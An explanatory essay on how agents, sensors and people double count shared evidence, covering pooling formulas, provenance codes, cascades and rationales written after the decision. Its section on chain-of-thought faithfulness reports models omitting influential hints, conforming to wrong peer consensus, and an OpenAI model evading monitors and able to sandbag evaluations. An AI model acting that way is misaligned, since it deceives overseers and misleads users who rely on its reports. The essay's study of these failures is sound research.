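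The average combines people who corrected almost fully with people who simply averaged what they saw. In Enke and Zimmermann's online appendix, median naivety is 0.68 for the standard-stakes group that saw averages and 0.05 for the group that saw the signals.

Participants had more trouble noticing the problem than doing the arithmetic. They did not double count when there were only two computers and two messages. When they received four messages built from the same two signals, naivety rose by 0.34, although the solution required no extra calculation. Alternating between tasks with overlapping and separate messages, which drew attention to the difference, reduced naivety by 0.25. The four-message result suggests that longer lists of reports make double counting more likely, even if the added reports contain nothing new.

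The computers in this experiment didn't learn from one another, so it provides little evidence about path repetition. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) tested that directly in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*. Participants moved one at a time, saw all earlier entries, and estimated the sum of all signals so far, including their own. The correct method is to add one's own signal to the latest entry. About 75% of participants did so, while the other 25% ignored the repetition, which caused some excess imitation and mild losses.

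In experiments where people see only others' actions, they follow their predecessors far less than they should, according to Weizsäcker's review of 13 datasets. Eyster and Rabin discuss this finding in their 2010 paper and argue that it is compatible with naive inference, although it seems to contradict it. People can give others' evidence too little weight overall and still give early signals too much weight compared with later ones, and it is this imbalance that leads a long line of people astray.

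### Measuring it in language models

Neither results for people nor evidence that models follow a crowd establishes how language models treat repeated claims. The song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues met the conditions for path repetition, because earlier counts influenced later ones. But the songs had no correct ranking, so the experiment can't show whether agents gave the counts too much weight.

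Enke and Zimmermann's design would need little change to measure how much a language model neglects source overlap. One set of prompts would give the model the four signals, and another would give it the overlapping averages. The difference between its answers would place the model on the same scale from 0 to 1. Prompts with more messages built from the same signals would show whether a longer context makes the neglect worse, as it does in people.

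The example with reports of 92.7%, 70% and 70% is a clear test of how a model handles path repetition. A model that adds up the reports outputs 98.6%, while one that corrects for the repetition outputs 30%. The prompt must state who read what, because otherwise 30% is not the only correct answer.

A second version of the prompt could tell the model that two of the reports already include the first. If the model then answers correctly, it had missed the overlap, and a developer could help by labelling the reports. If it still answers 98.6%, labels alone won't be enough, and the system would have to remove the repeated evidence before the model reads the reports.

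## Tracing evidence through written rationales

A written rationale can tell a reader what evidence is behind a reported probability. An agent might explain that it read a supplier's notice and ran one test, and that both pointed to H. Assume for now that rationales are faithful, so they list the evidence that actually produced the answer. (The next section drops this assumption.)

To pool reports correctly, the reader needs to know which items of evidence each agent used and how far each item moved the agent's log-odds. A citation alone shows only which item the agent used, though a reader who can open the cited document can judge its weight directly.

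### Counting shared evidence once

Suppose agents A and B report log-odds L_A and L_B, and the evidence they have in common would by itself justify log-odds of L_shared. If the prior is even and the items of evidence are conditionally independent, the pooled log-odds are

L_A + L_B − L_shared

The subtraction removes the second copy of the shared evidence. Engineers use the same rule to combine estimates from networks of sensors. In *Event-Triggered Distributed Target Tracking via PRIMEX*, Xia, Chang and colleagues (2026) express it in probabilities, as the product of the two beliefs divided by the belief based on the shared evidence alone. An uneven prior also counts as shared evidence, because both agents started from it.

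For example, suppose both agents read the supplier's notice and each runs its own test, and all three items favour H with a precision of 0.7. Each agent then reports log-odds of 1.69 (84.5%), and adding the two reports gives 3.39 (96.7%). This sum counts the notice twice, so subtracting 0.85 gives the correct value of 2.54 (92.7%).

With three agents, the reader adds the three reports, subtracts the overlap of each pair, and adds back whatever all three have in common. If a third agent also reads the notice and runs its own test, the reports add up to six signals. Each of the three pairs shares the notice, so subtracting the overlaps removes all three copies of it, and the reader adds one back. This leaves four signals, or 96.7%, compared with 99.4% for naive addition.

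The full formula for ten agents can have 1,023 terms. If a reader has ten complete rationales, it is easier to ignore the reports, list the distinct items of evidence and add each one once.

Listing the items also makes it clear when agents disagree about one of them. Suppose B thinks the notice has a precision of 0.9, while A still thinks 0.7. B then reports 95.5%. If the reader subtracts A's weight for the notice, B's weight stays in the total and the answer is 98.0%. If the reader subtracts B's weight instead, the answer is 92.7%. The reader has to decide which agent read the notice correctly, and could not have learned of the disagreement from the two probabilities alone.

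The sources named in a rationale have to be the original ones. In the earlier product recall example, the two agents' honest rationales would cite no document in common, so a reader who compared citations would still count the press release twice.

### Provenance codes

A system can keep the list of sources automatically. In PRIMEX, the scheme that Xia and colleagues build on, each original measurement has its own prime number, and each estimate is labeled with the product of the primes for the measurements it uses. If the notice is 2 and the two tests are 3 and 5, agent A's code is 6 (2 × 3) and agent B's is 10 (2 × 5). The greatest common divisor, 2, identifies the shared evidence, and the least common multiple, 30, is the code for the pooled estimate. A row of ones and zeros marking which sources an agent has used would work equally well.

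Matching codes mean that two agents have the same evidence, so neither learns anything from the other. In Xia and colleagues' method, a sensor also transmits only when its codes show that its sources have changed enough since its last message. In their simulations of sensors tracking a moving target, accuracy was competitive with existing methods and the sensors communicated more efficiently. Language-model agents could apply the same test before posting to a shared thread, but the sensor results don't show how well that would work.

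Knowing which sources are shared doesn't show how much weight each one carried. The sensors in this study keep only their latest estimate to save memory and computation, so they can tell which measurements they have in common but can only approximate the estimate those measurements alone would support. A rationale that records the weight of each piece of evidence would avoid this problem.

### Leaving out what the recipient already knows

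Agents can also avoid double counting by limiting what they send. In belief propagation, an algorithm that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, each message includes all the sender's information except what came from the recipient.

Suppose A talks only to B, B talks to both A and C, and all three have an h signal.

1. A and C each send B their own signal, 0.85.
2. B adds both to its own signal and reaches 2.54, or 92.7%.
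3. B sends A its own signal plus C's, or 1.69, and leaves out what A sent.
4. A adds this to its own 0.85 and also reaches 92.7%. C does the same with B's message to it.

If B had sent A its full belief instead, A would have counted its own signal twice and reached 96.7%.

This rule would fix the false consensus in the earlier example of a coordinator and 99 workers, where repeated averaging gave the coordinator's first estimate 34% of the final weight. The coordinator would send each worker the average of the other 99 estimates and the number 99, so the worker would know how much weight to give that average. Every agent would then reach the plain average of all 100 estimates, in which the coordinator's estimate has a weight of 1%.

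A coordinator that shares its view before asking for reports needs a similar correction. Julier's *Distributed Multi-Sensor Fusion* describes sensor networks in which a central node broadcasts its estimate, collects updated estimates from the others, and subtracts what it originally sent. This subtraction can reverse the coordinator's conclusion. Suppose a coordinator has two signals for H and tells ten workers that H has a probability of 84.5%. Each worker then finds one independent signal for L and reports 70% for H. If the coordinator adds up these reports, it becomes 99.98% sure of H. It should instead subtract its own broadcast from each report, which leaves ten signals for L against its original two for H, and a 0.1% probability of H.

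Belief propagation is exact only if the network is a tree, with a single path between any two agents. Suppose A, B and C can all talk to one another, each has an h signal, and no agent returns a message directly to its sender. After one round of messages, each agent correctly counts three signals. In the second round, A's message to B includes C's signal and C's message to B includes A's, so B counts five signals and reaches 98.6%. In the third round, B's own signal comes back to it around the loop in both directions, and it reaches 99.7%.

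Developers can enforce a tree by restricting which agents read each other's output, but this makes the system fragile. Julier points out that a tree has no spare paths if a link fails, and that engineers have to recalculate the records of shared information whenever the network changes. He also notes that in a network with arbitrary loops, no method that uses only local information can always be optimal and avoid understating its uncertainty.

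Source lists avoid this restriction. If every message lists the evidence it relies on, B can see that A and C are both passing on evidence B already has, no matter how many routes that evidence took.

### Subtracting evidence that arrives twice

Engineers call this kind of path repetition "data incest". Krishnamurthy and Poor (2013), in *Interactive Sensing in Social Networks*, give the example of a diner whose poor rating of a restaurant influences a second diner to rate it poorly too. The first diner then takes the second rating as confirmation of her own.

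Their method works out how much weight each earlier report should have, given who read whom. In their main example, reports 1 and 2 come first, and neither agent has seen the other's. Reports 3 and 4 each draw on both of these, but not on each other. A fifth agent then reads all four. It finds the weights by working backwards, with the requirement that every agent's own evidence counts exactly once:

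1. The new evidence in report 3 appears only in report 3, so that report has a weight of 1. The same applies to report 4.
2. The evidence in report 1 also appears in reports 3 and 4, so the weights of reports 1, 3 and 4 must add up to 1. Report 1 therefore has a weight of −1.
3. By the same reasoning, report 2 also has a weight of −1.

The fifth agent should therefore add the log-odds of reports 3 and 4 and subtract those of reports 1 and 2. Eyster and Rabin's formula for anti-imitation, described earlier, follows the same logic. Krishnamurthy and Poor's version works for any pattern of reading, as long as the agent can see every report with a nonzero weight.

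If it can't, exact removal is impossible. In their example, this happens when the fifth agent can't see report 2 and so doesn't know what to subtract. Suppose q = 0.7 and it sees that reports 1, 3 and 4 are all 70% for H. If the second agent had an h signal and the third and fourth had l signals, the evidence is balanced and the right answer is 50%. If the second had an l signal and the third and fourth had h signals, the right answer is 84.5%. The fifth agent can't tell which happened, so the best it can do is average the two answers, weighted by their probabilities, which gives 70%.

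A rationale would resolve this, because the third agent could state what it learned from the second. The fifth agent would then know the missing signal without seeing report 2. This is a strong reason to share reasoning as well as beliefs, since even a perfect record of who read whom may not be enough to separate overlapping reports.

In Krishnamurthy and Poor's model, the website's administrator removes overlap and shows each reviewer one corrected rating, but reviewers still share only their actions. The corrected rating makes the best use of those actions but can't recover signals that the actions never revealed, so a cascade can still form.

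### Pooling when the overlap is unknown

Sometimes rationales are missing or incomplete, and a reader can't tell how much the reports overlap. Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in 1997, is a cautious way to combine estimates in this situation. If two estimates of a quantity have independent errors with variances V_A and V_B, the precision of the best combination is 1/V_A + 1/V_B. Covariance intersection replaces this sum with a weighted average:

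1/V = ω/V_A + (1−ω)/V_B

where ω is between 0 and 1. The resulting V never understates the expected squared error, whatever the correlation between the two estimates, provided that neither estimate understates its own. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, call an estimator with this property conservative.

The equivalent for a yes-or-no question is a weighted average of the log-odds:

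ωL_A + (1−ω)L_B

Julier explains that this avoids double counting because the shared evidence has weight ω in one report and 1−ω in the other, which add up to one. The drawback is that each agent's private evidence also gets only a fraction of its proper weight.

In the example with the supplier's notice, both agents report log-odds of 1.69, so any weighted average is also 1.69. The table compares this average with naive addition for different amounts of overlap.

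| What the two agents used | Correct answer | Naive addition | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four different items | 96.7% | 96.7% | 84.5% |
| One item in common, one each | 92.7% | 96.7% | 84.5% |
| The same two items | 84.5% | 96.7% | 84.5% |

The weighted average is right only if the overlap is complete. A hundred agents that each report 84.5% would produce a pooled answer of 84.5%, even if each had separate evidence. *State Estimation*, a 2026 paper, makes the same criticism of covariance intersection, calling it pessimistic because it can't use any independent information in the data.

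Covariance intersection loses less if agents know different things. Forsling and colleagues describe two position estimates, each accurate along a different axis. Combining them is much better than using either alone, although the variance is still twice that of the best method for independent errors. But with only one quantity to estimate and variances of 1 and 4, covariance intersection keeps the better estimate and ignores the other. A yes-or-no question is closer to the single-quantity case.

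Engineers usually choose the ω that minimises the resulting uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, that would mean keeping the more confident report, which can overstate the evidence. Suppose both agents read the notice, which favours H, and A's test also favours H but B's favours L. A reports an 84.5% probability of H and B reports 50%. Keeping A's report gives 84.5%, but the three items together support only 70%, which is the result equal weights give.

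Even equal weights can leave the reader on the wrong side of 50%. In the earlier example, two agents read a strong report, found evidence against it, and both reported 70%. Any weighted average of their reports is also 70%, although the evidence as a whole supported only 30%. *Formal Definitions of Conservative PDFs* (Lubold and Taylor, 2019) proves a related limit for continuous quantities. Its strict definition requires a cautious belief to peak in the same place as the correct one, which no method can guarantee in general without knowing what the inputs have in common. Weighted averages satisfy only a weaker definition. Covariance intersection is therefore a reasonable fallback for a reader who lacks provenance, but it protects against overconfidence only on average, not in every case.

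### Evidence that no rationale can name

A language model can cite a document in its prompt, but it generally can't list the training data behind a judgement. Training adjusts the weights through many small updates and leaves no record in the model of which document caused which change. The model may remember a document that supports its view, but that document may not be what produced it. An honest rationale can therefore leave out evidence that every copy of the model shares.

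Suppose a model's training makes it lean towards H, and this leaning is equivalent to one signal of precision 0.7. Ten copies of the model each read a different document. Four documents favour H and six favour L. The copies that read a document favouring H report an 84.5% probability of H, and the other six report 50%. Their rationales cite ten separate documents, so a careful reader finds no overlap, combines the reports as independent evidence, and arrives at 99.9% for H. This counts the shared leaning ten times. Counting it once gives five signals for H and six for L, so the correct probability of H is 30%.

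Rationales allow a partial remedy for this error, though better citations can't prevent it. The reader can add up the evidence in the ten cited documents and ignore the reported totals, which gives 15.5%. An operator can also ask the model the question without any documents. If the model's stated confidence is accurate, its answer measures its leaning. The reader can then add that leaning once, which gives 30%.

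When the leanings come from different models, the reader should treat them as stronger evidence than one signal but weaker evidence than the same number of independent signals. If two models both lean towards H and their signals have a correlation of 0.5, the probability of H is 75.3% by the formula given earlier. Together, the two leanings add 1.12 to the log-odds of H, compared with 0.85 for one signal and 1.69 for two independent signals.

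Asking models the question without documents doesn't reveal errors in how they read documents. Suppose training has made a model give suppliers' notices too much weight. Ten copies that read ten different notices will all make this error, but it won't appear when the prompt contains no notice. Listing each document once doesn't correct the error either, because the copies still give each notice too much weight. The operator would need to check the model's reading of notices against cases with known outcomes.

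Sensor networks have a similar problem. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations*, a 2019 paper, gives two reasons why sensors end up with information in common. Messages can reach a sensor by several paths, and all the sensors use the same model of how the target moves. When the target swerves unexpectedly, all their predictions are wrong together. Julier notes that this happens whether or not the sensors have exchanged any information, so a record of messages wouldn't reveal it. PRIMEX has the same weakness, since it is exact for a fixed state but only approximate when the target's random movements affect every estimate.

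### Tracing a judgement to its training data

Training-data attribution tries to supply the missing references from outside the model. One approach searches the training text for passages that match the model's answer. Another estimates how the answer would change if particular documents had been left out of training. The second is closer to what a reader needs, because pooling depends on how far each source moved the model's log-odds, and a matching passage may not have moved them at all.

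Repeated text makes estimates of a training document's influence hard to use. Suppose a model learned a false claim from a thousand web pages, all copied from one press release. Removing any one page from the training data leaves 999 others, so the model's answer hardly changes and each page appears to have almost no influence. Removing all of them might change the answer completely. To measure that combined effect, the researcher must first group the pages by origin, but the origin is what the researcher was trying to find.

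Attribution is also least necessary for copies of one model, because they share all their training and a reader can count their shared leaning once without knowing where it came from. Attribution would add more for models from different companies, but it would require access to both models' training data, which few frontier developers publish. If two models' wrong answers both trace to the same press release, a reader has good reason to count their agreement once. Failing to find a common source is much weaker evidence that the models are independent, since the search may have missed it.

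A reader who only wants to pool the models' answers often doesn't need the list of documents. They can estimate the models' total overlap, whichever documents caused it, by comparing the models' errors on similar questions with known answers. But this estimate is an average over many questions, so it can't show whether two models share a source on the current question.

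## When a rationale is written after the decision

The methods in the previous section work only if rationales are faithful. But an agent can choose an answer for one reason and then write a rationale that omits that reason. An agent in a cascade can easily do this by copying its predecessors' choice and presenting it as its own conclusion.

### Text that depends only on the action

Suppose an agent chooses H and then writes a paragraph in favour of H without looking at its evidence again. Any agent that chose H would have written such a paragraph, whichever state is true. If a is the action and t is the text, then

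P(t | a, H) = P(t | a, L)

The ratio of these two probabilities is 1, so the paragraph adds nothing to the log-odds. This is a case of the data processing inequality, the result in information theory that processing a message can't add information about what it describes. The paragraph is a processed copy of the action, so the two together carry no more information about the state than the action does alone.

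A reader who treats the paragraph as further evidence therefore counts the action twice. If the first agent in a line chooses H, the action reveals an h signal and supports a 70% belief in H. A reader who mistakes the paragraph for a second h signal reaches 84.5%.

Counting a rationale written after the decision as new evidence is a worse mistake inside a cascade, where even the action carries no information. At q = 0.7, ten more agents who join a cascade on H leave the public belief in H at 84.5%. If each of them writes a supporting paragraph and a reader counts every paragraph as an h signal, the reader's belief in H rises to 99.996%.

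This result assumes that the text depends on the state only through the action. That assumption fails if the agent goes back to its evidence and includes some of it in the text, or if true answers are easier to argue for than false ones. For example, an agent may guess that a theorem is true before finding a proof, but a reader who checks the proof doesn't have to rely on the guess. How a rationale was produced matters most when it includes claims that readers can't check, such as what the agent saw.

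### When only some rationales are faithful

Applying Bayes' rule to the standard model shows how much readers can learn from rationales when only some agents report their true signals. This calculation does not come from a published study. Suppose a cascade on H has begun at q = 0.7, so every agent chooses H. A share f of the agents report their true signals in their rationales, and the rest argue for H regardless of their signals. Readers know f but can't tell the two kinds of agent apart.

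A supporting rationale has probability 0.7f + (1−f), or 1−0.3f, if the state is H. If the state is L, its probability is 0.3f + (1−f), or 1−0.7f. It therefore multiplies the odds of H by

(1−0.3f) / (1−0.7f)

A rationale admits an l signal with probability 0.3f if the state is H and 0.7f if it is L, so such an admission multiplies the odds of H by 3/7 for any f above zero.

| Share faithful (f) | Supporting rationale multiplies odds of H by | Log-odds it adds | Log-odds an admission subtracts | Average change per rationale if the state is L |
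|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 | −0.34 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.27 | 0.85 | −0.12 |
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 0.04 | 0.85 | −0.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | No admissions | 0 |

At f = 0.5, a supporting rationale is exactly as informative as the second agent's action in the 1992 model, where agents toss a coin when their evidence is evenly split. This is because in both cases, an agent with a contrary signal hides it half the time.

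Readers who use the correct weights eventually escape a wrong cascade if f is above zero, but it may take a long time. Their belief moves towards the truth about a third as fast when half the rationales are faithful as when all are, and about a seventeenth as fast when one in ten is.

Readers who take every rationale at face value may never correct a wrong cascade. They give supporting rationales and admissions equal weight, so they move towards L only if most rationales are admissions. If the state is L, admissions make up 0.7f of the total, where f is the share of rationales that are faithful, so f has to exceed 5/7, or about 71%. Below that level, these readers become increasingly certain of the wrong answer. Discounting the rationales helps only if the discount is roughly the right size. If half the rationales are faithful but a reader assumes that three quarters are, the reader still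 drifts towards the wrong answer.

An admission keeps its full weight because only an agent with an l signal writes one. Unfaithful agents make admissions rarer by the same factor in both states, so the factor cancels. This assumes that no agent admits to contrary evidence it doesn't have. A language model that adds a caveat to seem balanced would break this assumption. If f is 0.5 and a fifth of the unfaithful rationales contain an invented caveat, an admission subtracts only 0.59 from the log-odds instead of 0.85.

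In the calculation, agents with h signals support H whether or not they are faithful, so f matters only for agents with l signals. A developer should therefore measure how often agents disclose contrary evidence when they have it. That rate could be low even if most rationales in the log are accurate.

### How often models leave out what drove the answer

Researchers measure something similar by adding a cue to a prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, who biased prompts towards certain answers, for example by attributing an answer to a supposed expert. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their chains of thought (the step-by-step reasoning they write before answering).

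Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied this approach in 2025 to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it.

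Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. In those runs, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The "sycophancy" hint, in which someone else suggests an answer, is probably the closest of the six to a predecessor's choice. Models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time, the second-lowest rate of any type.

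In a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the thinking text that models write before replying, but in only about 28.6% of the replies. Agents that pass on just their replies to other agents therefore leave out most of the acknowledgements in their reasoning.

Acknowledging a cue isn't the same as reporting contrary evidence, so these rates aren't direct estimates of f. If they were, a supporting rationale would add 0.64 to the log-odds for a reader who sees the thinking text and 0.13 for one who sees only the reply. The 71% that a credulous reader needs falls between the two rates, so sharing the thinking text could determine whether such readers ever escape a wrong cascade.

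Leaving out the cue also makes path repetition harder to correct, because readers can't tell from the rationale that the agent followed the crowd.

The exact rates are uncertain. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rate for sycophancy hints, which is the most relevant to cascades, is among the least reliable because agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

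### When the task needs the reasoning

Some researchers accept these findings but dispute their importance. Young credits Baker and colleagues with arguing that a chain of thought can be informative even if it doesn't exactly match the model's computation, as long as it correlates with the behaviour a monitor is looking for. The evaluation organisation METR makes a similar point in the title of a 2025 post, which calls chains of thought potentially "highly informative despite 'unfaithfulness'" (cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, 2026).

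A model can also easily leave a multiple-choice hint out of its rationale, because it can copy a letter without working anything out. If a task requires a long calculation, the model may have to write down the steps to reach the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether answers depended on the written steps by inserting mistakes into them or paraphrasing them. The models relied heavily on their reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. On most tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning.

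This defence is weak in a cascade, because the group's answer is already in the prompt and an agent can copy it as easily as a hint. This is the situation in which an agent's written reasoning has the least to do with its answer. The defence is stronger if the system requires checkable work, such as a test run or a derivation, that an agent can't produce just by copying a conclusion.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a different objection, that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An agent might describe its steps accurately but not what prompted them. That may be enough for someone who wants to understand the steps, but a reader who is pooling reports needs to know whether the agent would have reached the same answer without the other reports.

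The newest evidence on frontier models concerns monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. It could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as describing a "substantial decrease".

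These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and its alignment tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. The evasion tests therefore show what the model can conceal, which matters for deliberate deception, but provide little evidence about what a cooperative agent leaves out by default. Even so, they make it unsafe to assume that rationales will become more complete as models improve.

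Some future reasoning may not appear as text. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which can repeat internal processing steps without writing anything between them. The safety experts it interviewed worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until a model's reasoning became completely opaque. Agents built on such models could still exchange rationales, but readers would have no chain of thought to compare them with.

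### Right evidence, wrong answer

Language models often give up correct answers when a group disagrees with them. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) had 23 open-weight models answer questions alone, then again after being told that several peers agreed on a different answer. When the peers were unanimously wrong, the models abandoned their correct answers on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of free-form factual questions.

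A changed answer doesn't prove that the model followed the group. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) points out that models may also revise an answer when merely asked to reconsider. In the 23-model study, though, the new answers clustered on the option the group had named, so a general tendency to revise can't fully explain the changes.

For cascades, it matters whether the rationale still includes the evidence the agent abandoned. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a lookup task in which the model had to link three facts scattered among system logs to find an identifier. Every prompt also contained a wrong identifier as a decoy. In some conditions, the prompt included a claim that two or more named AI auditors had all agreed on the decoy.

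Shehata and Li embedded the task in text from three existing benchmarks, and the clearest results come from SWE-bench, a collection of software issues. GPT-5.4 was right every time when the prompt mentioned no auditors, and 97% of the time when it named one auditor who endorsed nothing. When the prompt claimed that two auditors agreed on the decoy, accuracy fell to 23% and the model adopted the decoy in 74% of trials. The decoy was present in all three conditions, so the claimed consensus must have caused most of the drop.

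A judge model from another company scored the reasoning from 1, for citing none of the facts, to 5, for citing all three. GPT-5.4's average fell from 4.94 with no auditors to 3.40 with two. Shehata and Li divide 3.40 by 5 to get an "internal validity" of 0.68 and contrast it with the accuracy of 0.23. They conclude that the model often derives the right answer and then gives the wrong one to please the group.

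The scores don't fully support that conclusion. In *How LLMs Compute the Right Answer, Then Match the Swarm’s Wrong One*, a newsletter article about an earlier version of the paper, alphasignalai objects that a judge's rating of written reasoning can't reveal what the model computed internally. The scale also starts at 1, so reasoning that cites no facts still gets a validity of 0.2, and the average includes the trials that GPT-5.4 got right.

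The effect remains when the trials with correct answers are set aside. Those made up 23% of the trials and could score at most 5, so the rest must have averaged at least 2.9, near the middle of the scale. Many wrong answers therefore came with some of the facts that contradicted them. The averages can't show how many of these chains of thought reached the correct identifier.

The judge also rated whether the reasoning pointed out the contradiction between the decoy and the logs, with 1 for missing it entirely. GPT-5.4's average dropped from 4.84 with no auditors to 1.63 with two. The facts often stayed in the text, but the warning that they conflicted with the group's answer was usually missing. A reader might still have recovered the right answer by tracing the cited facts.

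When two auditors agreed on the decoy, Gemini 3.1 Pro adopted it in 17% to 28% of trials, depending on the background text, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. GPT-5.4's reasoning was also uninformative in some settings. With text from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the model scored only 1.07 for citing facts even when the prompt mentioned no auditors and every answer was right. A model may therefore have derived its answer even if its rationale doesn't show the derivation.

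GPT-5.4 had no good reason to defer to the auditors in these prompts, because they were fictional and gave no arguments, and the logs were enough to answer the question. In a true cascade, deferring can be right, and the agent would ideally explain that its own evidence favours L but the earlier choices outweigh it.

Evidence can also persist inside a model without appearing in any text. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) used questions that depend on an unstated intermediate fact. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, a model must first identify Spain. Each model answered correctly alone and then saw three scripted peers give the same wrong answer. Ni and Zou examined the model's internal activity as it began its second answer, using a tool that ranks the words the model is poised to produce.

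Models switched to their peers' answer between 8% of the time (Qwen3.5-4B) and 90% of the time (Llama-3.1-8B). When a model switched, Ni and Zou checked how often the original intermediate fact ranked among the top 100 words, compared with an unrelated control. The difference was 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, 22 for Qwen3.6-27B, 24 for Gemma-4-E4B and 3 for Llama. When they hid the model's first answer, the difference was 25 to 43 points across all four models, so the models weren't just reading the fact back from that answer.

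Ni and Zou call this a represented premise rather than a belief. The models also represented the intermediate fact behind the peers' wrong answer. Because the models gave only short answers without reasoning, the study doesn't establish whether a written rationale would have revealed the original fact. It does show that an agent can agree with the group while still representing contrary information that other agents never see.

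*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) compared agents' private and public statements. In groups of 20 agents, 16 were given a private view against a social norm, such as a return-to-office policy, and told that they wanted to fit in. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of these agents made neutral or supportive public statements. When the prompt omitted both this instruction and the claim that others supported the norm, the range was 52% to 92%. This is weaker evidence about factual questions, because the views were assigned and the topics had no correct answer. But the public statements were short rationales, and most concealed the view the agent had stated privately.

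### How explanations spread right and wrong answers among people

In an experiment with people, explanations given after a decision carried information that the decision alone did not. In *Explanations* (Graeber, Roth and Schesch, 2024), participants answered 15 financial questions and recorded a spoken explanation after each answer. These speakers were more likely to earn a bonus if their listeners answered correctly, so they had no reason to mislead. Other participants answered the same questions, learned one speaker's answer, and could then change their own. For some questions, they also heard the speaker's explanation.

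| | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before learning the speaker's answer | 55.4% | 55.2% |
| Correct afterwards | 59.5% | 62.7% |
| Switched from a wrong answer to the speaker's right one | 42.8% | 55.8% |
| Switched from a right answer to the speaker's wrong one | 23.1% | 22.9% |

Explanations helped right answers spread but did not reduce the spread of wrong ones. Showing participants the speaker's numerical confidence alongside the answer, however, did not significantly change how likely they were to copy it, compared with showing the answer alone.

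The explanations contained enough information for listeners to do much better. When speaker and listener disagreed, 55.8% of explanations for right answers included a sound argument, compared with 4.7% for wrong answers. A listener who could reliably recognise a sound argument should therefore have multiplied the odds that the speaker was right by about 12 on hearing one. That is nearly as much evidence as three independent signals of precision 0.7. The data processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because the arguments people could give for an answer depended on whether it was true.

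Listeners seem to have responded more to how speakers expressed their reasoning than to the quality of their arguments. Explanations for right answers were more detailed and better structured, and this difference in richness accounted for about 60% of the advantage that explanations gave to right answers, while differences in argument quality accounted for at most 25%. In a 2026 revision, Graeber and colleagues experimentally varied the richness of the wording and found that richer wording led more people to copy an answer, even when independent judges found the arguments identical.

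Richness is a useful cue only if richer explanations are more likely to be true. Graeber and colleagues warn that this link may weaken or reverse when speakers want to persuade, and note that conspiracy theories can be very rich. The link may also be weak for language models, which can write a detailed, well-organised case for almost any answer. Chen and colleagues' finding that models wrote longer reasoning when they omitted the hint is consistent with this, although length is only one part of richness and an unfaithful rationale can support a correct answer. If richness stopped tracking truth but readers kept responding to it, explanations would spread wrong answers as effectively as right ones.

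Readers who are warned that a rationale is worthless may still give it some weight, even though they would ignore a worthless probability. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) reports online experiments in which false numbers had little or no effect on people's beliefs, but false stories had a substantial one. A system that shares rationales with human readers may therefore do better to remove unreliable ones than to label them.

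## Agreement theorems and what repeated dialogue achieves

If readers can't rely on rationales, agents might still learn from one another by exchanging probabilities several times instead of once. Economists and computer scientists have studied such exchanges since the 1970s. Their theorems show that agents who reason correctly from the same starting beliefs must end up agreeing, and set an upper limit on how long this can take. But the agents may agree on a probability that their combined evidence contradicts.

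### Aumann's theorem

Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. A prior is a person's probabilities before they receive private evidence, and a posterior is their probability for the event afterwards. The result holds even if the two people have quite different evidence and neither reveals it.

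A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. An announcement they hear together makes its content common knowledge, but sending each of them the same message privately doesn't, because neither knows that the other received it.

The proof starts with the smallest set of possibilities that the two people commonly know to contain the truth. The first person's evidence divides this set into separate cases. If it is common knowledge that her posterior for an event is 60%, it must be 60% in every one of those cases, so the event has a probability of 60% across the whole set. If the second person's posterior were commonly known to be 40%, the same argument would give the event a probability of 40% across the same set. Because the two people share a prior, the event can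 have only one probability across that set, so their posteriors can't differ.

### How an exchange of probabilities works

Aumann also gives an example in which two people know each other's posteriors and still disagree. To make it concrete, suppose a service has failed for one of four equally likely causes, numbered 1 to 4. A restart will fix it if the cause is 1 or 4. Agent A's logs show only whether the cause is among the first two or the last two. Agent B's logs show only whether the cause is 4. Each agent knows what kind of logs the other has. The actual cause is 1.

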